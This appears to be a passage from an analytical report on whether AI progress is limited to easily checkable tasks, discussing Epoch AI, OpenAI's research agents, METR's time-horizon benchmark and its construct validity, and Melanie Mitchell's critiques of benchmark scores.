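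Models steer a humanoid no worse than they judge AI research, but they should steer it worse if distance were the explanation. A rival explanation is that models do well when people can check answers quickly and easily. Epoch AI raises this possibility about the recent acceleration in AI progress, which it measured mostly on mathematics and programming, and warns that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

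Being able to check answers helps a model both during and after training. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, and a fast automatic check provides millions. After training, a system can make many attempts and keep a correct one. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. With 100 independent attempts, its chance of success is 99.4% if it can recognise a correct answer, but still 5% if it has to pick an answer at random.

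This account also fits how OpenAI divides work between people and agents. In an earlier *Research acceleration* post, from September 2026, the company said its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

Automatic scoring doesn't explain all of these results. Epoch AI's training task and the board game both had clear numerical scores. Inference code can be run and timed, yet OpenAI's agents failed at most of the complex jobs. Part of the reason may be how slow and unreliable the scoring is, as in the training task. Each attempt took hours of processor time, which rules out the 1,800 tries per problem that NVIDIA's system had at the programming olympiad, and the score was noisy enough for a useless method to look good. Checks like these help a system much less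 than hidden test cases do.

Low scores on judgement tasks are also partly due to the difficulty of scoring judgement. If people agree with the experts' labels only 77% of the time, a model as good as those people would still be marked wrong on almost a quarter of the pairs. The best model in the original *TASTE* experiment scored 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 27 points above it for people.

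Checkability explains the results better than distance does, but the underlying cause may simply be what developers have trained their models on. They train on checkable work because it is easier to train on. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need work that is easy to check but that no developer has trained for. The board game comes closest, and models did badly at it. This evidence covers only one game and three older models, but it suggests that checkability is not enough without training.

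### What the benchmarks measure

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its name suggests. A test can predict other scores well and still have poor construct validity. For example, children's shoe sizes predict their vocabulary but don't measure it.

METR's time horizon is a useful case because many people rely on it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. But METR says an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could do an eight-hour day of someone's job. Its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and it compares models with skilled people who are new to the project. When its researchers judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, the agents performed substantially worse.

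Time horizons are an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time hardly changed, so METR's chart is a better guide to how fast models are improving at this kind of task than to how much work they can do.

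In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave three reasons why a high benchmark score may not show the ability it seems to. The model may have seen the questions in training, it may fail on reworded versions, or it may have found a shortcut that works only on the test. She argued that AI researchers should adopt the controlled experiments that psychologists use to study children and animals.

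Mitchell and her colleagues later tested AI models on puzzles about coloured grids, asking for the rule behind each answer as well as the answer itself (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*). Some models matched or beat people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features of the grids and missed the intended idea more often than people's did. Measuring accuracy alone would have overstated how closely the models resembled people.

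Live contests avoid the first of Melanie Mitchell's problems because the questions are new, and an olympiad proof leaves less room for a short cut than a multiple-choice test. Her separate objection to reading contest wins as signs of general ability, made in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), is that it is a fallacy to treat success at a narrow task as a step along a continuum towards general intelligence. AI has done better since 2025 than she might have expected, as models that won at contest mathematics were followed within a year by models that did research mathematics. There is much less evidence that the contest winners were also a step towards good judgement about which research to do.
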